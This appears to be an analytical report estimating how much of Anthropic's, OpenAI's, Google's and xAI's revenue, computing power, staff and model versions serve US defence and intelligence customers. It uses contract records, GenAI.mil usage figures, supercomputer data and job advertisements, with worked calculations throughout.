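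Anthropic's largest figure doesn't belong in N. Rao estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that Anthropic might lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon. Those firms also use Claude for ordinary business. An engineer at an aircraft maker who asks Claude to tidy a spreadsheet is not doing national-security work, even if her employer might cancel its subscription for fear of the Pentagon. Not all of the more than $500 million of recurring revenue that Ramasamy expected from the public sector in 2026 belongs in N either, because his wider department also covers civilian agencies.

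Anthropic's national-security share for 2026 is probably below 1% on the broad count. A planned business of $500 million would have been about 1% of the year's revenue, and the government then dropped Claude, which removed part of that business. The strict count is probably several times smaller, and the Pentagon agreement that drew most of the press coverage may have contributed a few hundredths of a percent of revenue.

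### Why SpaceX's government sales don't measure Grok

Now that xAI is part of SpaceX, it no longer publishes separate accounts that could serve as a denominator. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restates earlier years as if xAI and the social network X had always belonged to the group, so its 2025 figures cover rockets, satellites, Grok and X.

About a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 sales reportedly went to US government agencies, and AI brought in about 17% of its revenue. Given only these figures, the government's share of Grok's revenue could be anything from zero to 100%. For every $100 of group revenue, the agencies paid $20 and the AI business took in $17. If the whole $20 paid for launches and satellite services, the government share of the AI revenue was zero. Because the agencies spent more than the AI business took in, they could also have bought its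 entire output, which would make the share 100% and leave $3 for rockets.

The group's revenue figures also barely respond to changes in Grok's government business. Suppose that government customers provided 5% of Grok's revenue, a high share compared with Anthropic's. That would be 85 cents of every $100 of group revenue. If xAI then doubled its government business, the agencies' share of group revenue would rise from 20% to about 21%, a change that one extra rocket launch could hide. The agencies' share also includes civilian customers such as NASA, and if the AI figure includes advertising on X, Grok's own revenue is less than 17% of the group total.

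The contract record is a better place to start. The AIQ Phase agreement has a recorded obligation of $2 million and a ceiling of $100 million a year. The ceiling would equal 5% of revenue for an AI business with $2 billion a year, or 2.5% for one with $4 billion. The $2 million would be 0.1% or less for either. SpaceX also signed one of the May 2026 agreements, whose value is unknown. xAI's share could be the highest of the four because the same ceiling is a larger percentage of a smaller company's AI revenue, but there is no good evidence that the Pentagon has come close to spending up to the ceiling.

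### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish accounts like Anthropic's. Known defence obligations to OpenAI total $5.5 million, with $2 million from the CDAO and $3.5 million from Cyber Command. Adding the Cyber Command deal to a year of the CDAO ceiling gives an upper figure of $103.5 million. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $10 billion. The known obligations are about 0.05% of $10 billion, and the upper figure is about 1%. Revenue has grown since, so the shares for 2026 should be lower, unless defence sales have grown at least as fast.

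The 1% is an upper bound only for those two agreements. Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models to government customers through its own cloud, and neither company publishes how much of that use is military. An estimator could reasonably assume that OpenAI's total military revenue is of the same order as what Anthropic planned for before the dispute, a few hundred million dollars a year at most. This guess by analogy would be too low if the Pentagon had moved a large part of its classified work to OpenAI after dropping Claude.

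For Google, the main difficulty is choosing D. Its parent, Alphabet, reported about $350 billion in revenue for 2024, including about $43 billion from Google Cloud. A year of the CDAO ceiling is 0.03% of Alphabet's revenue and 0.2% of Google Cloud's. Alphabet doesn't report revenue separately for its Gemini models, so a share comparable to Anthropic's can't be calculated. The 0.03% figure is low mostly because Alphabet's revenue includes Google's advertising business, which is unrelated to military AI sales.

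In September 2025 Google also won a one-year, $3.7 million order under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's shared contract for buying cloud services, according to HigherGov. The order might include use of Gemini, or it might cover only storage and computing. If N includes it, D should cover all of Google Cloud, not just the AI models. There may be many more such orders. Adding this one to the CDAO obligation gives $5.7 million, which is certainly less than the Pentagon pays Google for all cloud services.

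The table below shows the shares that can be calculated for direct Pentagon business. The ceiling column is based on assumed Pentagon spending of $100 million a year with each lab, plus the Cyber Command agreement for OpenAI, and excludes pass-through sales.

| Lab | Obligations on record | As a share of revenue | Share at the ceiling rate | Revenue used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.0 million (July 2025) | 0.04% | 2.2%, but under 1% on Reuters' account of the prospectus | $4.59 billion, 2025 |
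| OpenAI | $5.5 million (June and October 2025) | 0.05% | About 1% | $10 billion run rate, June 2025 |
| Google | $5.7 million (July and September 2025) | 0.01% | 0.2% | Google Cloud's $43 billion, 2024 |
| xAI | $2.0 million (July 2025) | 0.1% | 5% | $2 billion, assumed for illustration |

Anthropic is the only lab in the table with an independent check on the ceiling method, which gave at least twice the true figure for its direct sales. This suggests that the other three ceiling shares are also too high for direct sales, but one case can't show by how much.

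### Use that brings in little money

Some government use of AI hardly affects revenue because the labs give it away or sell it cheaply. GSA (2025) set the price of its government-wide agreement for Claude at $1. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, the company promised to keep supplying its models to the department and the national-security community "at nominal cost" for as long as the transition required. Claude could therefore keep answering many military requests while the defence share of Anthropic's revenue fell almost to zero.

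OpenAI went further in September 2026. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a multi-year agreement under which federal, state, local and tribal governments pay half the usual price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. At the normal fee, 100,000 licences would bring in $18 million a year, not counting usage charges. Under the agreement they bring in nothing, although OpenAI still has to supply the chips needed to answer officials' questions.

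## Estimating the share of computing power

Discounts like OpenAI's can make a lab's share of computing power higher than its share of revenue. The computing share is also harder to measure, partly because "government compute" can mean machines the government owns, cloud capacity a company keeps for government customers, or the computing power a lab uses to answer government requests. For a lab's share, N should be the last of these. Most public figures are for the first two and are often far larger.

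Chips also differ in speed, so a plain count is misleading. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips and money behind AI, converts them to "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the conversion rough because a chip's real advantage depends on the task.

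### Machines the government owns

In March 2025 the largest known publicly owned AI supercomputer was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear-weapons laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) put its performance at 22% of that of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis and the largest known privately owned machine at the time. Colossus then had about 200,000 H100-class chips, so El Capitan was equivalent to roughly 44,000. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, according to the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, compared with an estimated 300 for Colossus.

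The government's newest AI machines, Solstice and Equinox, are going to Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, which does mostly civilian research. The Energy Department says Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. The table converts these counts using Epoch's figures for the GB200, a Blackwell chip that needs about 2.1 kilowatts once installed.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Power | Status |
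|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (Lawrence Livermore) | about 44,000 | about 30 MW | Running |
| Equinox (Argonne) | about 25,000 | about 21 MW | Expected in 2026 |
| Solstice (Argonne) | about 250,000 | about 210 MW | Planned |

NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. Solstice is much less certain. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers on his own website, found it unclear who was paying for it, where it would be built or what research it was for. Solstice should be listed as planned until it is running.

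The Pentagon's High Performance Computing Modernization Program runs supercomputers for the armed services' researchers. El Capitan was the largest known public system in March 2025, so none of the program's publicly known machines can have been larger. Ten machines of that size would total 440,000 H100-equivalents, which is surely an overestimate for the program.

The NSA does not publish a count of its chips. When it opened a data centre in Utah in 2014, press reports put the site's power supply at about 65 megawatts. If all of that power went to modern AI chips, it could run the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s, though much of the site presumably stores data. The agency may have added substantial capacity since then, but a site as large as the labs' would be hard to hide because it would need hundreds of megawatts. Epoch already uses satellite images to track the growth of xAI's second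 Memphis site.

All of this is small beside the private total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running. El Capitan is about 0.3% of the running total, and adding both Argonne machines would bring the share to 2%. The share is similar when measured by power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Solstice would need about 2% of that.

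Pilz and colleagues classified AI supercomputers by owner and found that companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7 times a year, and that of the leading public ones 1.9 times. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers and probably covers government machines better than private ones, so the true public share was probably below 15%. The 15% also includes universities and the governments of every country, so it is not a national-security share.

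By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 80% private share, because Epoch counted all AI chips at those five companies, whereas Pilz and colleagues counted every private owner but only large machines. Private companies have built quickly since then. SpaceX's two Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, and El Capitan is about 3% of their size. Epoch expected the world's stock of AI compute to roughly triple during 2026. Adding Equinox to El Capitan's 44,000 H100-equivalents would bring the total to about 69,000, an increase of only 60%, so the government's share has almost certainly kept falling unless Solstice or a similar machine is already running.

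Government ownership alone doesn't put any of these machines in a lab's N. El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons, and the chips doing that work aren't running GPT or Claude. If a weapons laboratory installed an OpenAI model on its own machine, the chip-hours spent on that model would count as national-security use of a frontier lab's work. They would also have to be added to D, because Epoch's total for OpenAI covers the cloud capacity OpenAI rents and would not include chips in a government building. Counting only government-owned machines can also understate the government's use of AI, since agencies can rent private supercomputers through the cloud.

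### Cloud capacity kept for secret work

A cloud company has to keep the chips in its classified regions separate from the rest of its network, so it can't use them for commercial customers when government demand is low. The capacity set aside for the government is therefore usually larger than the amount the government uses, and may be much larger.

Very little is public about how much computing power is running. Under the May 2026 agreements, all eight companies are to provide resources at both classified impact levels, but the War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, does not give chip counts, megawatts or opening dates.

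In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. At Epoch's estimate of 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, that capacity would equal almost a million H100-equivalents, close to the total Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

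Dividing one by the other would give a share of more than 80%, which is absurd. The 1.3 gigawatts are planned capacity, and the budget is a maximum because it is stated as "up to" an amount. Two of the three kinds of region the capacity is for are classified, but the third, GovCloud, also serves civilian agencies and private companies. Even in the classified regions, customers can run weather models or databases on the same machines. An estimator should record the 1.3 gigawatts as planned and the amount running as unknown.

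A smaller invented example shows how to use such a figure if one appears. Suppose Amazon sets aside 5,000 chips in a classified region for Claude, and analysts keep them busy 10% of the time, which is equivalent to 500 chips in constant use. Epoch counts a chip as used by a lab if the lab has it available, busy or idle, so 5,000 is the right number to divide by Epoch's totals. Using 500 instead would require a total that counts only busy chips, which outsiders would have to guess.

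### The labs' totals

The best public estimates of the labs' own computing power come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it disclosed its capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated which Nvidia chips OpenAI was probably adding each year, divided the power by what each type needs and got about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion is close, at 1.64 million.

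Anthropic's total is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to make a rival look small. Anthropic's cloud bill was also only about 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, which suggests a smaller fleet than the memo does. Epoch still puts the total above a million H100-equivalents, partly because Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic alone had about 470,000.

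The table also includes a rough upper limit on N based on contract value. Each lab's 2025 Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year over two years. Cloud companies charged roughly $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour under long contracts in 2025, so $100 million would rent about 67 million chip-hours, or 7,600 chips running all year. The last column divides 7,600 chips by each lab's total.

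| Lab | Computing power, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | $100 million of chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 0.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 0.6% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.2% |

These shares overstate the computing power that the agreements themselves would fund, since the $100 million would also have to pay for engineers and the labs' profit. The $2 million that the Pentagon had recorded for each agreement would rent only about 150 chips for a year. But the shares are not an upper limit if a lab supplies its model below cost, as Anthropic did under the $1 GSA agreement, and they leave out pass-through sales.

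For Google, the denominator should be the computing power of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, including what it takes to serve Gemini. As Epoch AI stresses, this differs from the chips Google owns, because Google rents many of them to other companies and uses others for its own products. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Perhaps 3.4 million of them were running, and DeepMind probably had a little under half of those. Dividing by all 5 million would make the national-security share of DeepMind's computing power look less than a third of what it should be.

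Cloud sales cause a different mismatch. Epoch includes the chips that run Claude on cloud partners' services in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves the Microsoft chips that run OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total, and including them might raise that total by up to about 25%. If an Army unit uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the request probably falls outside both N and D. The sale may not appear in OpenAI's revenue either, since Epoch reports that OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models in April 2026. A broad count should add such use to both N and D.

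### What the GenAI.mil user count measures

GenAI.mil is the only platform with enough public numbers to estimate national-security computing power from usage. The 1.3 million users that the Pentagon cited in May 2026 are a cumulative count, so someone who logged in once in December counts as much as someone who uses the platform every hour. The War Department's earlier announcement, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, referred to "unique users".

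The user count probably includes many people who logged in only once. In a letter introducing the platform, quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote, "I expect every member of the department to log in". An order like that raises the count whether or not people find the tool useful.

Press reports have sometimes overstated the figure. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users, but it was almost certainly the cumulative count. Even one prompt per working day from that many daily users would have produced about 30 million prompts a month, and the Pentagon had reported only "tens of millions" for the platform's first five months combined.

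In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a weekly user figure for GenAI.mil at a public event, and reporters reported it differently. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* has "up to 2 million people a week", while *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives 2 million as a minimum for a single week. A weekly count is much better evidence of use than a cumulative one, but a single week of high use may not be typical. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the total of 1.7 million users that *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported three weeks earlier. Either at least 300,000 people tried the platform for the first time in those weeks, or the 1.7 million was already out of date. New users are plausible, because the Pentagon had just added two popular models.

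Until 31 August 2026, GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The earlier figure of 1.3 million therefore reflects use of Gemini, so the matching D is the capacity that Google DeepMind devotes to inference.

### From users to chips

The calculation multiplies the number of users by the daily requests per user and the tokens per request, then divides by the number of tokens a chip serves in an hour. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long, and the count includes both the tokens the model reads and those it writes.

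The Pentagon's total of "tens of millions" of prompts should mean between 20 million and 90 million. With 1.3 million users and about 100 working days, that is 0.15 to 0.7 requests per user per day. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Was the Only AI on the Pentagon's Classified Networks* (2026) reached almost the same range. That site is unsigned and gets other figures badly wrong, including Anthropic's revenue, but readers can check this calculation themselves.

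The other two inputs are assumptions. A short question and answer might use about 1,000 tokens, and a request with a long uploaded report might use 50,000. The number of tokens a chip serves in an hour depends on the size of the model, the mix of input and output tokens, and how often the chip is idle. A range of 1 million to 20 million tokens per hour for each H100-equivalent, including idle time, seems wide enough to contain the true figure.

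In the middle case, 1.3 million users make an average of 0.4 requests each on a working day, or 520,000 in total. At 5,000 tokens per request, that is 2.6 billion tokens. A chip that serves 5 million tokens an hour would need 520 hours to process them, so 22 chips running around the clock could do it within a day.

For D, Epoch's evidence weakly suggests that DeepMind used about 1 million of its 1.58 million H100-equivalents for research and training. That leaves about 600,000 for inference, or 14.4 million chip-hours a day. An even split between the two uses, like OpenAI's in 2025, would leave nearly 800,000 for inference, so the share would be about a quarter lower.

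| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per user per working day | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Tokens per request | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Tokens served per chip-hour | 20 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| Chip-hours per working day | 10 | 520 | 45,500 |
| Chips running around the clock | less than 1 | 22 | 1,900 |
| Share of DeepMind's inference capacity | 0.00007% | 0.004% | 0.3% |

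The high result is more than 4,000 times the low one but is still well below 1%. The result depends most on the number of tokens per request. Raising that number from 1,000 to 50,000, with the other assumptions at their middle values, increases computing use fiftyfold, from about 100 chip-hours a day to 5,200. Tokens per chip-hour can change it twentyfold, and requests per user less than fivefold.

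The Pentagon's figure of 1.3 million users does not affect the estimate, because the calculation divides the prompt total by the number of users to get requests per user, then multiplies by the number of users again. If the Pentagon had reported 2 million users and the same number of prompts, the estimated chip-hours would be identical. A token count from the Pentagon would improve the estimate.

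Agents are the main reason to take the high case seriously. The Pentagon also reported that its people had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil. An agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one task, rereading the same documents each time, so a single prompt can use far more than 50,000 tokens. If most of these agents went unused after their creators tried them out, they would hardly affect the average, but a few thousand busy ones might use more tokens than all the clerks.

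The timing of requests matters if Google sets chips aside for the platform. In the high case, using 45,500 chip-hours within an eight-hour working day would take about 5,700 chips, or nearly 1% of DeepMind's inference capacity. Those chips would sit idle at night unless Google could lend them to other customers.

Use in September 2026 was probably heavier. If 2 million people each make ten requests a week, the platform handles 4 million requests per working day. With the middle values for tokens, that takes 4,000 chip-hours, or about 0.03% of DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025. The share reaches a few percent only under several extreme assumptions at once. If each person made ten requests every working day, each request used 50,000 tokens, and each chip-hour processed 1 million tokens, the platform would use about 7%. But that would mean 100 million prompts a week, more than the platform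 handled in its first five months.

The September requests also go to three labs, in proportions the Pentagon has not published, and the labs have much more computing capacity than they did in December. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 or 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, about three times their capacity a year earlier. Because newer chips do more with each watt, Epoch expects this to give them about four times the computing power. If government use of OpenAI's models only doubled over the same period, the government's share of OpenAI's computing power would halve.

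### Use without users

GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, so the estimate leaves out Maven, the intelligence agencies and everything else on classified networks. None of these publishes a prompt count, but an estimator can still calculate how much classified use would take up 1% of a lab's inference capacity.

If a lab has 600,000 H100-equivalents for inference, 1% is 6,000 chips, or 144,000 chip-hours a day. At 5 million tokens per chip-hour, those chips would process 720 billion tokens a day, enough for more than 14 million requests of 50,000 tokens each. To use that capacity, ten thousand analysts would each have to send more than 1,400 requests a day, which nobody could do by hand.

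Automated software could use far more computing power than staff typing questions. An agency that collects enormous amounts of text might have a model read each intercepted message or report as it arrives. There is no public evidence that an agency does this with a frontier model at anything near that scale, and most agencies would probably use a small, cheap model for the first pass, but we can't rule it out from user counts. The estimate for GenAI.mil is therefore good evidence that office work by Pentagon staff uses a tiny share of a lab's computing power, but much weaker evidence about intelligence work.

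### When a defence contractor owns the chips

Who owns a data centre doesn't reliably show whether it is used for military work. SpaceX is a defence contractor, but in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, the first Memphis site, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for the capacity.

Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is nearly a quarter of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025, so counting it as defence-related because of its owner would put Anthropic's national-security share at more than 20%. Anthropic rented the chips to meet fast-growing demand for Claude, nearly all of which comes from ordinary commercial customers. At the time, the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems.

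The rent would also be a poor measure. It is $15 billion a year, 150 times the yearly ceiling of Anthropic's old Pentagon agreement, and the lab pays it to the contractor.

Counting chips by owner can also distort SpaceX's share. After the Anthropic deal, about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100-equivalents were left for its own lab in mid-2026, not counting any cloud capacity it rents. Dividing Grok's military use by the whole 1.4 million would understate the share by about a fifth. The error should have grown in October, when Google was due to start renting 110,000 of SpaceX's chips.

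## Estimating the share of staff

None of the four labs appears to publish how many of its staff work for defence and intelligence customers. Job advertisements are the best public evidence, because the labs post hundreds of them and often describe the customer in them. They allow a rough estimate for Anthropic, which has published both a full list of openings and a recent headcount.

### Who belongs in the count

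Four kinds of employee could belong in N. The most visible are the salespeople and policy staff who deal with the government. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was looking for an account executive for "DOD/IC" (the Department of Defense and the intelligence community). OpenAI has a National Security Policy team inside its Global Affairs department, according to its job advertisement *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*.

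A second kind is engineers who work alongside the customer, whom the industry calls forward deployed engineers. In *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, OpenAI seeks people who will "embed" with its most important government customers, which can include both military units and civilian agencies. The other two kinds are employees with security clearances and researchers who adapt models for government use, such as those who work on Claude Gov.

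The same person can easily belong to several of these groups. For example, Anthropic's *Solutions Architect, National Security* is part of the sales teams and helps agencies fit Claude into their own systems. The job also requires an active Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material, and it includes travel to customers' sites and passing customers' needs on to the research teams. Adding up the groups would count this employee three times. An estimator should make one list of people and then decide how much of each person's time to count.

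Job titles and departments aren't enough to answer that second question. OpenAI's Security department protects the company, but it also employs people who work with public-sector customers, as OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* shows. The engineers described in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Public Sector* build products for governments of all kinds, so only some of their time counts toward N.

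### Why clearances are a poor measure of work

A security clearance is the government's permission for someone to see classified information, but it doesn't show how many hours they spend on classified work. Suppose a lab has 100 cleared employees, of whom 20 work on classified projects full time, 30 do so half the time and 50 attend one classified meeting a month. Their classified work adds up to about 37 full-time jobs, so counting clearances would overstate it almost threefold.

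Some cleared employees do work that is not for a defence customer, even on the broad count. Anthropic advertised for a national-security policy specialist who holds a Top Secret clearance or held one in the past two years. The job includes working with national-security partners on testing and deploying models, but also writing policy proposals and taking part in public debate.

Counting clearances can also miss people. GenAI.mil runs on unclassified networks, so an engineer could plausibly spend all year supporting it without needing a clearance.

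### Counting the advertisements

The method has five steps:

1. Save the lab's complete list of openings on one day, with the full text of each advertisement, because companies take them down when they fill the job.
2. Mark every advertisement that requires a security clearance or names a defence or intelligence customer.
3. Mark separately those that mention government customers in general, since some of that work may be for defence.
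4. Divide each total by the number of all advertisements.
5. Adjust the result, because vacancies show where a company is hiring and not where its staff already are.

Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed about 409 openings on 7 March 2026, and Anthropic listed about 436 on 23 April. Zero G Talent, a recruitment site, listed 404 in May. The March and April lists contain only titles and locations, so the table is a hand count of titles and does not include a search for clearance requirements. The last column applies the percentages to Anthropic's 5,300 employees without adjustment.

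| What the title names | 7 March | 23 April | Equivalent in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, intelligence or national security | 3 (0.7%) | 2 (0.5%) | about 25 to 40 people |
| Any government customer, including those above | 18 (4.4%) | 21 (4.8%) | about 230 to 255 people |

The fall from three to two probably doesn't reflect a real change. The job missing in April was a manager of national security policy, and the April list has no policy or recruiting section. Without those sections, the March list has 2 such jobs out of about 384, or 0.5%, the same share as in April.

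Only 2 of the 436 openings in April matched, so one more matching advertisement would have raised the share by half. Even if the openings were a random sample of Anthropic's staff, which they aren't, that count would be consistent with a true share of about 0.1% to 1.7%.

The broad count lies somewhere between the two rows. Of the 21 government titles in April, 11 name federal civilian, state or local customers. Six of the others could plausibly involve national-security work without being limited to it. Two of these involve selling through federal partners, which could include defence contractors. Another two cover public-sector contracts and finance, and the last two cover public-sector customers in Britain and Australia. Adding these six to the two clear cases gives 8 of 436, or 1.8%. Titles can be hard to classify. For example, Anthropic files a job on the March list selling to the Department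 of Energy under civilian sales, but the department includes the nuclear-weapons agency.

### What titles miss

Searching the full text of the job postings would find more of these roles. The title of OpenAI's government engineer job mentions only "Gov", but a copy of the posting, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, on a recruitment site lists an active Top Secret clearance as a requirement. Counting by text instead of title would therefore move the job from the second row of the table to the first.

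Support staff are even easier to overlook. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a security officer to add people to classified contracts, manage their clearances and brief them on the rules. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes an Industrial Security team that does the same kind of work. These employees don't work on models, but their jobs exist because of classified work, so they belong in N.

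Researchers are the biggest gap, because no research title on either Anthropic list mentions a government customer. The people who work on Claude Gov may be ordinary researchers who spend a few weeks a year on it and the rest on the commercial versions. If so, job advertisements would not reveal them, and the company's time records would be the only good evidence.

### From vacancies to staff

When a company grows slowly, its job openings can be a very misleading guide to the makeup of its staff. Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees, 50 of them in defence, advertises 200 jobs, 20 of them in defence. Defence accounts for 10% of the advertised jobs, but after the firm fills them all, only 70 of its 10,200 employees, or 0.7%, will work in defence.

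Anthropic has grown so fast that this matters much less. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the company's registration filing, reports that its workforce rose from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. At least 82% of the staff joined during those 21 months. If 0.5% of these newcomers took national-security jobs, the share is now about 0.4% assuming none of the original 940 did such work, or a little under 0.6% assuming 1% of them did.

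This calculation assumes that Anthropic's openings in the spring of 2026 resembled its hiring over the whole period, which is doubtful. Anthropic once advertised for a "founding leader" of its public-sector solutions team (*Manager of Solutions Architecture, Public Sector, Applied AI*), so the team was new then, and earlier hiring probably included fewer government jobs. The spring lists also date from the weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, when the company was still advertising for federal salespeople. Those openings are better evidence of the business it hoped to win than of its existing business.

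The estimate also needs correcting for how long jobs stay open. A vacancy that takes six months to fill appears in many more daily lists than one that takes six weeks, and jobs that require a clearance are probably slow to fill because few candidates have one. Anthropic's *Solutions Architect, National Security* (2026) first appeared on 20 February. The job was still on the April list, and a recruitment site had a version of it, Anthropic's *Solutions Architect, Applied AI (National Security)*, in August. If defence openings stay up twice as long as others, their share of hires is about 0.2%, half their share of advertisements. Advertisements can also understate the defence share, since a company may hire several people through one advertisement.

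### Other ways to check

Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn show current staff, unlike job advertisements. An estimator could start with a named leader, such as Anthropic's public-sector head, Ramasamy, and then look for colleagues who mention defence customers or clearances. This search would probably include veterans who now work on commercial products and miss intelligence specialists who keep their profiles vague. The resulting count is most useful as a lower bound, after the estimator has removed people whose defence work was for a previous employer.

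Company statements can establish that a group exists. After its February 2026 deal to run models on classified networks, OpenAI said that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). So at least some employees have clearances and a role in those deployments. We can't tell from the phrase whether there are five of them or two hundred, or what they do.

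The available figure for OpenAI's total staff is also imprecise. The recruitment site that copied OpenAI's government engineer advertisement gives the company's size only as 5,001 to 10,000 employees. Fifty people would be 1% of the smaller number and 0.5% of the larger.

Labour costs provide a check that doesn't depend on advertisements. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about $1.2 million per person per year, including stock, if divided among 5,300 people. The real average was higher because Anthropic had fewer employees then. At $1.2 million each, the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement, spread over two years, would have paid for at most 84 people, or 1.6% of the September workforce. The $2 million on record would have paid for fewer than two. Anthropic had other defence business, and a lab may assign more people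 than a contract pays for in the hope of winning later work, so the number of staff on defence work may have been higher. But the Pentagon agreement alone probably would not have supported a team of several hundred.

### What the contract papers add

The Pentagon's agreements with the four labs are better evidence of how closely lab staff work with the military than of how many do. According to Biddle, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that range from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and all four agreements provide for sharing data in both directions. The documents also describe how much influence the Pentagon expects the companies to have over its use of their technology. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the most notable terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance,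 targeting and killing.

If the labs carry out these terms, they will do much more than sell software licences. A few engineers who help design a targeting tool could affect military operations more than a hundred people who sell office subscriptions, so a lab could be deeply involved even if only a small share of its staff does this work.

The papers don't supply a headcount, however. A contract describes only what each side may ask of the other. Even a clause that provided for briefings, joint exercises or a lab engineer stationed at a combatant command wouldn't show whether the Pentagon had ever used it, or for how many people. The same wording could cover one engineer who visits a command twice or ten who work there all year. Staffing plans, invoices for labour or lists of cleared employees would answer the question, so they are the first things to look for in future releases.

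### A range for Anthropic

Between about 0.2% and 2% of Anthropic's staff, or roughly 10 to 105 people out of 5,300, probably worked mainly on national security in 2026. The lower figure is the strict count of job titles, halved in case defence jobs stay open longer than others. The upper figure is the count that includes the six ambiguous jobs, rounded up slightly for security and research staff who do this work but whose titles don't show it. The best single guess is about 1%, or some 50 people, because the strict count leaves out several kinds of job that certainly exist.

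This is weak evidence even for Anthropic. It rests on the titles in two lists, seven weeks apart, from a company in a dispute with its main defence customer. The lower end of the range depends on two advertisements, and the whole range would be too low if many researchers spend part of their time on government models. The range shouldn't be applied to OpenAI, Google or xAI, which kept their Pentagon business and may have added staff for it.

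## Estimating the share of model versions

A researcher who spends a few weeks a year on a government model may not show up in job advertisements, but the model itself is often announced publicly. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, and the Pentagon issues a press release when a new model joins GenAI.mil. An estimator can list these releases beside each lab's public models and work out what fraction of the models serve defence and intelligence users. The hard part is deciding whether a release is a different model or the same model under another name.

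### What counts as one version

A workable rule is to count a model as a new version only when its weights (the numbers learned in training) or the requests it refuses differ from those of every earlier release. A new server, contract or product name alone doesn't make a new version.

Claude for Government is a good test of the rule. According to Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* (2026), the product sends every request to Google's cloud, inside an environment approved under FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security. New public models usually become available there within two days of their commercial release, often on the same day, without a separate audit of each model. Federal staff are therefore using the public models on a secure server.

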